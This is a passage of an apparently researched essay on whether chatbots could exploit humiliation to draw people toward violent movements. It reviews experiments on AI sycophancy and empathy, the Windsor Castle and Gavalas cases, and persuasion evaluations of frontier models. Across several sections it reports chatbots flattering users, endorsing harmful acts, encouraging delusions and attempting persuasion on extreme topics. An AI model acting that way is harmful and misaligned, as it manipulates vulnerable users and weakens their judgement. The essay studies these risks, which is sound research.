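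There are also reasons to expect less from personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two techniques that rely on understanding the listener: moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out personal experiences through sympathetic conversation. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. A clumsy reference to someone's humiliation could backfire, as the wrongly tailored charity posts did, or make the person suspicious.

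Researchers could test this by asking volunteers about a recent setback and having an AI encourage all of them to join a harmless cause, such as a local conservation group. The AI would connect the cause to the volunteer's own setback for a random third, to a stranger's setback for another third, and to no setback for the rest. If the first group were no more likely to sign up than the others, a chatbot would gain little from a user's humiliation, at least by using it in an argument.

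## Can a chatbot make a person feel significant?

To exploit a humiliation, a recruiter has to make the person feel significant and tie that feeling to a cause, as well as win an argument. According to premise 3, an AI can do this. Feeling significant can mean being heard, being respected, being needed or having a role, and an AI is better at providing some of these than others.

### Being heard

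People feel heard when someone seems to understand what they said and care about it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak, in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), asked people to describe a difficult situation and gave them a reply written by either a person or an AI. The AI's replies made recipients feel more heard than the human replies did. But recipients felt less heard if they believed a reply came from AI, whoever had written it. The two effects seem to cancel out, since people in that experiment who knew the true source felt equally heard by humans and AI, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

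In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) report nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told participants that humans had written some of them. Participants found those replies more empathic and felt better after reading them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, which are hard to believe from a machine.

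After a humiliation, however, knowing that the listener is a machine may help. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, had 600 employed Americans imagine that a supervisor had been rude to them for arriving late. Participants wrote about the incident and then heard the same recorded message of support, supposedly from either a coworker or an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). A second experiment with 1,099 people found a similar advantage for AI over a stranger on a support hotline.

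These results seem to contradict Rubin's, since both teams kept the words the same and changed only the supposed source. The results may differ because a rebuke from a boss is embarrassing, and embarrassed people may care less about warmth than about not being judged. That would make chatbots especially attractive to humiliated people. But if people don't fear a chatbot's judgment because they think it has no opinions, its approval should not mean much to them either.

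People usually prefer a human listener when they can choose. In four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between a human's reply and an AI's, with accurate labels. They chose humans more often, but rated the AI's replies higher when they chose them. Some of the difference in ratings could arise because people picked the AI when they expected to like its answer.

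The replies are also less personal than they seem. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* found that between 83% and 90% of AI replies in its main sample fit a single sequence of moves that included validating feelings and paraphrasing. Replies written by people varied more. Someone who reads one AI reply cannot tell that most other users would get one with the same structure, though a regular user might notice.

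### Being respected

If significance depends on the respect of people whose opinions one values, a chatbot's praise should make a user feel significant only if the user values the chatbot's opinion or takes the praise as a sign of what other people would think.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, which are now old, so current rates may differ.

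Companies sell companion chatbots partly as a way to feel valued. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) quotes an advertisement saying that the companion app Replika makes users feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you". A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can also praise things the user did weeks ago.

Many people do not recognize a chatbot's praise as flattery, even though it praises almost everyone. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* notes that the models' replies rarely stated outright that users were right, and instead used neutral-sounding language to recast bad behaviour as "unconventional" or "nuanced". A user who reads such a reply may conclude that any fair-minded person would take their side. The chatbot then affects their sense of worth through what they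 believe about other people, even if they do not care about a machine's approval.

In the most realistic of Cheng's three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right than people with the disapproving one. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so these differences combine the effects of approval and criticism.

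Knowing that the approval came from a machine did not protect people. In another of the experiments, 801 participants read AI-written replies and were told that they came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the "human" replies more, but what they were told about the source made no significant difference to how far a reply changed their judgement of themselves. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) also describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

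Even warning people about a chatbot's flattery does little to reduce its effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less, but felt just as understood, validated and cared for, and were not significantly less convinced that they were in the right.

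The warnings may still have had a small benefit. The best estimates are that they reduced people's conviction by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, depending on the wording, and the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 0.20. In Cheng's similar conversations, the gap between approval and disapproval was roughly 0.6 standard deviations, so even a reduction of 0.20 would remove only about a third of it.

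### Do people think better of themselves afterwards?

A man can become convinced that he was right to shout at his brother without feeling that he matters more. Two projects measured how people rate themselves against others, which is closer to significance.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, testing chatbots that agreed or disagreed with participants about politics. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which either affirmed their views, questioned them or behaved as it ordinarily does, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. Chatbots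 that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People who talked to the agreeable chatbots also became more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of validation from those of information. Some chatbots only agreed or disagreed, while others also gave facts. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable but didn't change people's views, which is a problem for premise 3. Praise might keep a user coming back, but to make their views more extreme, the chatbot would also have to supply a one-sided case for the cause.

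The rise in self-regard may not last. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than users of the neutral one, and increasingly so as the weeks passed. But at the end, they did not rate themselves significantly higher against the average person.

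The two projects' results may differ because Rathje's team measured self-regard after a single political discussion, whereas Ibrahim's measured it after three weeks of conversations about personal dilemmas. A person who has just heard that their politics are correct may briefly feel clever. Neither team specifically recruited people who had recently been humiliated, and such people may need the praise more. But in the three-week trial, the main effects were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, which is some evidence that isolated users are not especially susceptible.

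### Being needed and having a role

A person is needed when someone else would be worse off without them. A companion chatbot can generate messages about missing its user, but it isn't harmed if the user leaves. A user who understands this has little reason to feel needed.

*You Talkin' to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with a long history of mental illness who was deeply attached to a ChatGPT persona he called Juliet. Taylor came to believe that OpenAI had murdered Juliet, and a week later police shot him dead when he wielded a knife. Someone who believes that a persona can be murdered may well believe that it needs protection. Taylor's illness makes his case a poor guide to other users.

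A more ordinary way for a chatbot to make people feel needed is to direct their attention to people who do need them, such as a daughter or the users of a local food bank. This works even if the user knows the chatbot is a machine, because the need is real. The same method would work for a violent movement, whose chatbot could present the user as the defender of a persecuted people.

A role also depends on recognition from other people. A club treasurer has duties, and other members notice whether the treasurer performs them. A chatbot can give anyone a title and a list of tasks, but if nobody else recognizes the role, it is a game, and most users would know that. The man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle apparently did not know it. According to Allen, he believed that his AI girlfriend was an angel and that he was an avenging Sith Lord. Allen also cites the extremism researcher Matt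 Kriner, who says would-be attackers have created and talked to chatbots modelled on the Columbine school shooters. Such a chatbot could offer a role that other people do recognize, since a subculture already treats the Columbine killers as saints. None of the experiments on sycophancy or empathy tested whether a role assigned by a chatbot makes people feel that they matter.

### Can a chatbot stand in for a network?

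A chatbot can give a person some recognition and supply the narrative in the 3N model. The experiments on conspiracy theories showed that it can also make a narrative believable, which is part of what a network does. It may also make harmful acts seem more acceptable. The 11 models in Cheng's study endorsed users' conduct in 47% of cases where users described doing something harmful, such as lying or forging a signature, although these acts are far less serious than murder. A chatbot cannot confer status by itself, because status depends on what other people know and think.

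There is still a serious case that simulated approval is enough. Varga, in HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot*, compares a user's attachment to a chatbot with the bond between a recruit and a trusted handler, who builds rapport, finds weaknesses and isolates the recruit from other influences. In Ibrahim's three-week trial, participants felt more understood by people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group. Some lone attackers have had imagined comrades, which also suggests that a network may not have to be present to motivate someone. Attitudes to machines can also change. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to a sceptic about AI empathy, argues that if empathy is valuable only because of how the recipient regards its source, people could come to regard AI differently.

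The opposing argument is that significance requires the esteem of real people. An employee whose manager mocked him in front of his team still has to face them the next morning, even if a chatbot was kind to him the night before. Approval also means less when it is easy to get. A player learns much more about her ability from a demanding coach's praise than from the praise of a chatbot that approves of nearly everything. This view fits Wenger's studies, in which people preferred human empathy, and Ibrahim's trial, in which self-regard showed no lasting rise.

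The second case is stronger for most people. The experiments that favour simulated approval measured whether users felt understood or in the right, which is different from having standing in a community. The exceptions are people who believe the chatbot is conscious and people who do not expect to regain anyone else's respect. To make other users feel significant, a chatbot would probably have to persuade them that real people respect them, or would if they acted, for example by describing a movement that honours its fighters. This would make their imagined network more vivid, but it would be a weak substitute for comrades who can reward loyalty and notice when someone does not turn up.

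### Restoring and exploiting

A chatbot can make people feel they matter without harming them. It restores significance if it helps them recover a sense of worth that they can keep without the chatbot and without serving anyone else's purpose. It exploits their need for significance if it uses that need to make them serve someone else's purpose at their own expense. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a company that trains a model on users' ratings may produce one that flatters them, because people rate flattery highly.

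Kind words can do either, so the tone of a conversation is a poor guide. Better guides are whether the recognition depends on accepting a cause, whether the chatbot hides who benefits, whether the person gains or loses other sources of worth, and whether the person would still endorse the conversation after learning how it worked.

Here are four hypothetical cases. A woman tells a chatbot that a colleague insults her in meetings, and it helps her describe what happened and decide whom to tell. A divorced man talks every night to a companion app that praises him whatever he says, and the company earns more the longer he subscribes. A laid-off worker tells a political party's chatbot that he wants to be useful, and it invites him to canvass with the local branch. A humiliated student meets a violent movement's chatbot, which does not reveal who runs it, treats him as worthless unless he joins,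 and encourages him to drop his friends.

| Case | Depends on a cause? | Hides who benefits? | Other sources of worth | Endorsed if explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | No | No | Wider | Probably |
| Flattering companion | No | Partly | Narrower | Uncertain |
| Political campaign | Partly | No | Wider | Probably |
| Violent movement | Yes | Yes | Narrower | Probably not, unless already committed |

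Some evidence suggests that the supportive listener can help. In the two studies in *Empathy on Demand* (2026), replies from general-purpose models made people more confident that they could cope with verbal harassment, apparently because they felt heard. They may not actually cope better, but their confidence is in their own ability and does not require them to keep using the chatbot.

The flattering companion is harder to judge. In Ibrahim's trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Users' approval of the flattery would not settle the matter, because many would probably approve. When 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, and in the warning-label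 experiment, people who knew about the flattery were only slightly less willing to return.

The campaign recognizes volunteers partly because they support its party. This alone is not exploitation, since choirs and charities also value people for supporting their work. The worker knows who is asking, meets real people and can leave without losing his other friends. The party would be exploiting people if it secretly searched for those who had just lost their jobs and made them feel that only the party valued them.

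The danger for the student is that his worth depends on the cause while his other sources of recognition disappear, so leaving the movement would mean losing the only recognition he has left. A recruit's endorsement of how he was influenced is an unreliable safeguard here too, because a committed member might accept the manipulation as worthwhile. A violent movement that was completely honest with its recruits might not exploit them at all, but it would still be dangerous to everyone else.

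### How much of premise 3 is true?

The claim that an AI can make a person feel significant is partly true. Experiments show that chatbots make people feel heard and approved of, and that flattery makes them surer that they are right, even when they know they are talking to a machine. One set of experiments also found a rise in self-regard after a short conversation, but the three-week trial found no such rise. It is only an inference that a chatbot could make someone feel needed or give them a role they take seriously. The best-known examples involve people who had lost touch with reality.

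Researchers have not directly tested whether a chatbot can tie a person's feeling of significance to a cause. Rathje's experiments came nearest, because the agreeable chatbots both flattered people and strengthened their political attitudes. But participants already held those attitudes, and the one-sided facts strengthened them, not the flattery. No one measured whether participants came to feel that they mattered *because* of their politics.

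Flattery could even reduce the appeal of a cause. In an experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim's team found that those who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough than those who had used a neutral one. A chatbot might satisfy the need for significance in the same way. But if it only makes users feel wronged and in the right, they may still want recognition that it cannot give. A chatbot built to recruit then has an advantage, because it can put them in touch with real members of the movement.

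## From a changed mind to recruitment

According to premise 4, when a chatbot persuades or flatters people, the change is large and lasting enough to lead some of them to join a violent movement or act for it. Most experiments test only for much smaller steps. In Costello's study, AI models made people much more confident in conspiracy theories but hardly more willing to post about them, and posting is a far smaller step than joining a violent group.

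### Sympathy, contact, commitment and action

Someone who sympathizes with a violent movement believes that its grievance is real, and perhaps that its violence is justified. They can believe this privately, without giving anything up. To make contact, they need a way to reach the movement and members willing to answer a stranger who might be a police officer. Commitment means giving up money, friends or a career for the cause, and continuing to do so after the initial excitement fades. To act, a person also needs the means and an opportunity, and has to overcome fear and moral objections to hurting people.

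Chatbots are best suited to creating sympathy. They might also help with contact, even by accident. Safeguards typically respond when users ask for illegal content or banned groups, but *Large Language Models May Promote Radicalization via Exposure to Extremist Content* points out that the internet text used to train models may link harmless material to more extreme material. Commitment is harder to produce because it usually depends on comrades.

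Not everyone takes these steps in order. Some people join because their friends have joined, and they adopt the beliefs later. A lone attacker may never contact a group.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in ten goes on from each step to the next. Of 10,000 sympathizers, 1,000 make contact, 100 commit themselves and ten attack. If a chatbot created another 10,000 sympathizers, ten of them would attack if they were as likely as the original group to take each step. They might be less likely, because the original sympathizers may have had years of anger behind them or a friend in the movement. If the chatbot's converts were half as likely to take each of the three steps, only about one would attack. A measured rise in sympathy is therefore not enough to estimate the number of recruits.

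### Which stages have evidence behind them

The model that the University of Copenhagen announced gives the most detailed account of how AI might take someone through the whole process. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four stages. In the first, exposure, recommendation algorithms show people extreme or polarizing content. In the second, reinforcement, personalized feeds and suggested groups surround them with people who agree. In the third, group integration, they come to identify with an extremist community, which may include AI companions and coordinated AI accounts posing as people. The fourth is violent action. The researchers call the model a hypothetical guide and expect many people to stall, go back or leave.

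They also separate what studies have established from their own conjectures. The table summarizes their assessment. For the last stage, they give only a brief note on triggers.

| Stage | Better supported | Contested or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Negative material attracts attention, and familiarity makes it more appealing | Whether algorithms push ordinary users towards extremism, and whether risk factors found offline work the same way online |
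| Reinforcement | Like-minded clusters form online, and AI can write persuasive content | How far algorithms cause the clusters, and whether people who crave significance are more susceptible to them |
| Group integration | Like-minded groups grow more extreme, and chatbots tend to affirm their users | Whether a bond with a chatbot motivates people as a bond with comrades does, and whether it leads to violence |
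| Violent action | Some triggers, in offline settings | Whether the same triggers work after online radicalization |

Much of the evidence on the first two stages comes from social media rather than chatbots. An internal Facebook analysis from 2016 attributed 64% of joins to extremist groups to the company's own recommendations, but Kunst and colleagues note that nobody knows how many of those users would have found the groups anyway. However, an experiment with automated accounts found that YouTube's recommendations did not, on average, radicalize users. When researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months, political polarization did not fall significantly.

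Kunst and colleagues reply that violent extremism is a "tail phenomenon", so an algorithm could leave the average user unchanged and still find the few who are susceptible. They are right that these experiments cannot rule out such an effect, but the experiments do not support it either. Showing that it exists would require studying those few people.

Companion chatbots matter most in the third stage. A human conspirator may get scared or have moral doubts, but a companion designed to always take the user's side may never object. Kunst and colleagues therefore argue that AI can provide the validation of a group without the restraint other people impose. A chatbot may be worse than a human comrade at keeping someone committed to a cause, but it may also be less likely to talk them out of it.

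So far the evidence for that argument is indirect. Criminals already use language models to build relationships with romance scam victims, and research suggests that victims often find the AI more trustworthy and empathetic than human operators. This shows that AI can build the kind of trust a recruiter needs. But recruiting someone for violence is different, because scam victims typically think they have found a partner and don't expect to risk prison. Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that the case for chatbots leading people to violence rests mainly on anecdotes and extrapolation, and that no one yet understands what would make a user follow a chatbot's violent suggestions.

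Even someone who is ready for violence may never commit it. The review lists several possible triggers, including an attack on the person's group, a call from a leader, a new opportunity and a personal crisis that lowers inhibitions. If a personal crisis can be a trigger, a humiliation could matter more at the end of the process than at the beginning, which would fit the stronger evidence linking losses to violence among existing extremists. Milan Obaidi, one of the review's authors, told the University of Copenhagen that AI can amplify known psychological mechanisms but does not create radicalization "out of the blue".

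*Radicalization and the internet*, a review of 382 publications from 2000 to 2025, found persistent gaps in research that follows people over time or tests causes. Recorded cases are therefore an important source of evidence, though they vary greatly in reliability.

### The Windsor Castle attacker: what the court found

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences. After hearing six days of psychiatric evidence, the judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the evidence and the court's findings.

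Chail conceived the plan in early 2021 and bought the crossbow on 9 November. He did not join the companion app Replika until 2 December, so Sarai, the chatbot he created there, cannot have given him the idea or led him to buy the crossbow.

Chail had suffered several losses. After leaving college he struggled to find settled work, his twin sister left for university and his grandmother died. In April 2021 the Ministry of Defence Police turned him down, and he also failed to get into the army. One psychiatrist thought that these rejections and a sense of personal failure had fed his plan. But Hilliard accepted that Chail had made some of his applications to get close to the royal family, so he already had the plan when the rejections came, though they may have strengthened it.

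A quest for significance fits the evidence better than a single humiliation. Chail told the prosecution's psychiatrist that he had wanted to give his life purpose, and his journal mentions a "need for being known". He also presented the attack as revenge for people humiliated because of their race and for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops killed Indian civilians. He had connected his own lack of purpose with his anger on behalf of a group before he used the app.

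Sarai did give Chail recognition. He told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it did not think so, and it reassured him when he wondered about acting earlier than planned. Two of the psychiatrists thought this support might have encouraged him. He also believed he would be united with Sarai after death, which he described as quite a big motive.

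But the chatbot had also replied that Chail's purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds, realized he was not a killer and gave himself up. The judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. The chatbot therefore appears to have encouraged Chail and later helped to stop him.

No group recruited Chail. His ideology was largely his own, and combined the destruction of old empires with the Sith Lords of *Star Wars*. The judge found that by Christmas he was psychotic, depressed and autistic, though the prosecution's psychiatrist disagreed about the psychosis and the autism. The judge concluded that the psychosis had begun in September at the earliest and had built on Chail's existing idea of killing the Queen. Illness helps explain why he believed the chatbot was an angel, but not why he first had that idea.

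Kunst and colleagues present Chail's case as an example of hidden radicalization by a chatbot. The court's chronology supports only the narrower claim that a chatbot reinforced an existing plan. Kenneth Yeo Yaoren reaches the same view in *When AI Agents Recruit*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Yeo also discusses two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024. They had pledged allegiance to Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots, which makes them closer to recruits than Chail was. Yeo thinks the chatbots amplified the teenagers' existing beliefs but were not the main source of them.

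### Jonathan Gavalas: what his father alleges

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself in October 2025. In March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had drawn Jonathan into a delusion and sent him on armed "missions" near Miami's airport. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) and the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* report the claims and Google's response. Unlike the findings about Chail, the claims about Gavalas are one side's allegations.

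There is independent evidence that Gavalas had suffered a loss. According to the Miami Herald, county records show that he faced a domestic violence charge over an incident in January 2025, allegedly on the night his wife said she wanted a divorce. A few months later the couple stopped paying their mortgage. He began talking to Gemini in August, at first about everyday things like shopping and travel. The family's lawyer told O'Brien that Gavalas had gone to Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games.

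Gavalas allegedly received much more recognition than Chail did. According to the complaint, as described in the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from captivity. If that is accurate, the chatbot gave him affection, an important role and a cause. He allegedly travelled to the airport area armed, expecting to intercept a truck that never came.

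Google calls the conversation fantasy role-playing and says Gemini told Gavalas that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. According to the complaint, Gemini answered no when he asked whether they were role-playing. Both accounts could be true of different moments in a conversation that lasted weeks. The complaint does not include full transcripts, so it is hard to tell which parts of the story came from Gemini and which from Gavalas.

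Neither newspaper account describes a political or religious movement recruiting Gavalas. His supposed enemies included federal agents, but his cause was the chatbot's freedom. The lawyer says Gavalas had no history of mental illness. That does not rule out a first episode, and a man who believes a chatbot is his captive wife has lost touch with reality, whatever the cause. The strain of the divorce and the criminal charge may also have contributed.

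The New Republic argues the case shows that chatbots can push vulnerable people towards radicalization. If a court confirms the allegations, they will show that a chatbot can lead someone with no known violent cause to prepare for violence, which would be important evidence for premise 4. It would be weaker evidence that a political movement could recruit in the same way, because a recruit to a real movement has to share beliefs with other people and usually has to work with them.

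People who ask a chatbot for help with an attack have usually already decided to commit one, so alleged planning is not evidence that the chatbot recruited them. After the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned an account belonging to the attacker the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities". The New Republic also cites five cases in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks. In one of them, a pupil stabbed schoolmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in 2025.

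### What extremist groups do with AI

There is good evidence that extremists use AI, but most of it concerns propaganda and attacks. In ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (October 2026), Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova count at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. They looked for operational uses, so their count doesn't measure how often groups use AI to recruit.

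Nigerian jihadists appear to have gone furthest in organizing their use of AI. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge interviewed former Boko Haram members and reports in ADF Magazine that Boko Haram and Islamic State West Africa Province have specialized AI units and internal training. Violent groups can therefore adopt AI systematically, but the uses described are planning attacks and solving problems with weapons, not winning over recruits.

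Propagandists also use AI to reach more people. According to RSIS, a pro-Islamic State media outlet appears to have used it in 2023 to transcribe and translate an announcement about the group's new leader, and the group has used AI-generated newsreaders to present broadcasts in several languages. The Indonesian extremist Aman Abdurrahman built his reputation by translating Arabic texts in prison, and inspired many people to pledge allegiance to Islamic State. AI can now do much of this once slow work, but a translation still has to persuade its readers, and they have to find other members.

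Personal recruitment has depended on people like Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian fighter in Syria who built a following on Facebook and Telegram. His informal manner and claim to religious authority won people's trust, but recruiting this way took much of his time. A chatbot could save a recruiter that time, but Yeo states that there is currently no evidence of chatbots being used in an organized way to radicalize people.

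Yeo mainly warns that AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks using other software, could eventually find vulnerable people, approach them through invented personas and direct them to private extremist communities. Users would then no longer have to find a recruiting chatbot themselves, which Allen identified as an obstacle. Yeo writes that such agents in the hands of lone actors are no longer just a theoretical possibility, but supports this by describing what the technology can do rather than by citing a case. The agents would also need convincing accounts to make a credible first contact on platforms that try to detect fake ones.

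Researchers might be missing some recruitment that is already happening, because private conversations are hard to observe. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) warn in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that AI-generated extremist content often escapes moderation systems designed to catch obvious names, slogans and calls for violence. They also found that jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilists use the same tools differently. Boko Haram's use of AI may therefore be a poor guide to its use in forums where men bond over romantic rejection. A chatbot that exploited personal humiliation might have more success there.

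Still, if chatbots had recruited large numbers of people for organized groups, some of those people would probably appear in trials or in interviews with former members. Broekaret and Clarke caution against assuming that a new technology will bring mass radicalization just because it gives terrorists new capabilities. Current evidence shows that AI has been used to assist propaganda and planning, but organized recruitment by chatbot is still a forecast.

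### Rare recruits and false alarms

An example with invented numbers shows why there could be a serious problem even with so few cases. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, a tenth of whom have recently suffered a significant loss. Without the chatbot, one in 100,000 of those people would join a violent movement, and using it doubles their risk. For simplicity, the example ignores recruits among the other 900,000 users.

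Now suppose the company builds a detector that catches every future recruit and is 99% specific, meaning it correctly clears 99% of people who will not be recruited. The table shows the results for this service and for one with a billion users.

| | One million users | One billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a recent loss | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Recruits without the chatbot | 1 | 1,000 |
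| Recruits with the chatbot | 2 | 2,000 |
| False alarms if it screens everyone | About 10,000 | About 10 million |
| False alarms if it screens only users with a loss | About 1,000 | About 1 million |

On the smaller service, the detector would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every real recruit. Even if the company somehow knew which users had suffered a loss and screened only them, there would be about 500 false alarms per recruit. To reduce that to one, the detector would have to be 99.998% specific. Real detectors would also miss some recruits. Kunst and colleagues add that automated systems can mistake researchers, journalists and satirists for extremists. An alarm might justify a closer look at a conversation, but it would be very weak evidence that the user was going to be recruited.

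If a chatbot doubled the risk of recruitment from one in a million to two in a million, the one extra recruit among a million users would be easy to overlook, but a service with a billion users would produce 1,000 extra recruits. If the chatbot raised the risk by only a tenth, it would still produce 100. A single attacker can kill many people, so even a tiny effect on each user could do great harm.

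Such an effect would also be very hard to detect. On the smaller service, a doubling of the risk raises the expected number of recruits from one to two. If the chatbot had no effect, there would still be about a 26% chance of seeing two or more recruits. If it doubled the risk, there would be a 41% chance of seeing one or none. For an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, researchers would need to compare about 2.4 million chatbot users who had suffered a loss with as many similar non-users, and find out which of them had joined a violent movement.

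National statistics would not solve the problem. If the other 900 million users of the larger service faced the same starting risk, there would be 10,000 recruits without the chatbot and 11,000 with it. A war or a new extremist movement could easily change the total by more than 1,000. People who turn to a chatbot after a loss may also be lonelier than those who turn to friends, so a higher recruitment rate among them would not by itself show that the chatbot caused it.

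The same difficulty applies to any good that chatbots do. Chail's surrender came to light only because he had already broken into the castle grounds. If a chatbot talks someone out of violence earlier, there may be no arrest, trial or news report. Recorded cases therefore cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower violence overall.

### Is premise 4 true?

Premise 4 is plausible for people who already have a violent plan or strong extremist beliefs. Chatbots can strengthen beliefs and approve of bad decisions, and two psychiatrists thought that the chatbot Sarai might have encouraged Chail. With enough users, this would probably lead at least one person to attempt violence that they would otherwise only have thought about. But no one has shown that this happened in a particular case, and Chail might well have gone to Windsor without Sarai.

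It is unproven that AI persuasion can recruit people with no earlier commitment. No documented case shows a chatbot recruiting such a person into an existing violent movement, whether on a recruiter's instructions or by accident. An effect that lasts a month in an experiment also falls far short of the sustained commitment that membership requires.

A few well-documented cases would establish the premise. The Gavalas lawsuit could provide the first, if full transcripts show that Gemini introduced the cause and the missions. If they show that Gavalas introduced them and Gemini went along with them, the case will look more like Chail's.

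## How to test AI models for this risk

Court records and lawsuits show what one chatbot wrote to one troubled user. Premise 5 is that models will behave this way, and to measure how often they do, researchers have to hold comparable conversations with many models and count the failures.

These tests measure either whether a model will argue for extremism when asked or whether it escalates a grievance without being asked. Experiments with volunteers measure whether it changes people's minds. Other tests measure whether models will help with attacks, which is a different danger. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that about a third of answers from 27 models gave a would-be attacker usable help, and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed.

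A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. It may refuse to write a recruiting speech but still agree with a lonely user that a particular group is to blame for his troubles. It may also try to persuade people without being good at it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* discusses Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which found that the model was more likely than earlier versions to try to manipulate people but found no evidence that it was more effective. The odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but the estimates were so imprecise that chance could explain the increase.

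### Models told to persuade

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes how FAR.AI tests a model's willingness to persuade. The tested model is instructed to convince a user of a statement. Another model plays the user, who initially rates their belief in the statement at 20 or less on a scale from 0 to 100. A separate evaluator model classifies whether the tested model's latest message attempts to persuade, and its classifications largely matched those of human readers. The 600 statements are split equally among six categories, which range from harmless facts to acts that almost everyone condemns, such as kidnapping.

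FAR.AI's February 2026 update tested three newly released models. On a low reasoning setting, which limits how much a model reasons before it answers, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the most harmful topics. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so on 35%. On the high setting, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to about 25%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings. Rewording the instructions changed Gemini's rate somewhat, but it still attempted persuasion on 75% of the topics with a shorter version.

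Companies need to repeat the test for every release, because a score describes only one version of a model in one setting. Google improved Gemini 2.5 after hearing from FAR.AI. According to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a later release of the model was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics than its predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro then lost that improvement.

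The results for GPT and Claude show that a company can get compliance on extreme topics close to zero. But the same two models refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or undermine human control of AI. In a five-week course project in January 2026, Begmuratov ran part of FAR.AI's test on four models that anyone can download. They tried to promote conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases. This matters because a conspiracy theory can lead a humiliated user to blame an enemy for a private misfortune.

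None of these tests involved a personal loss. The simulated user objects to the statement on principle and has no history for the model to exploit. The test also gives the model an explicit order, so it cannot show how an ordinary chatbot responds to a bitter user who gives no such order.

### Users who bring a grievance

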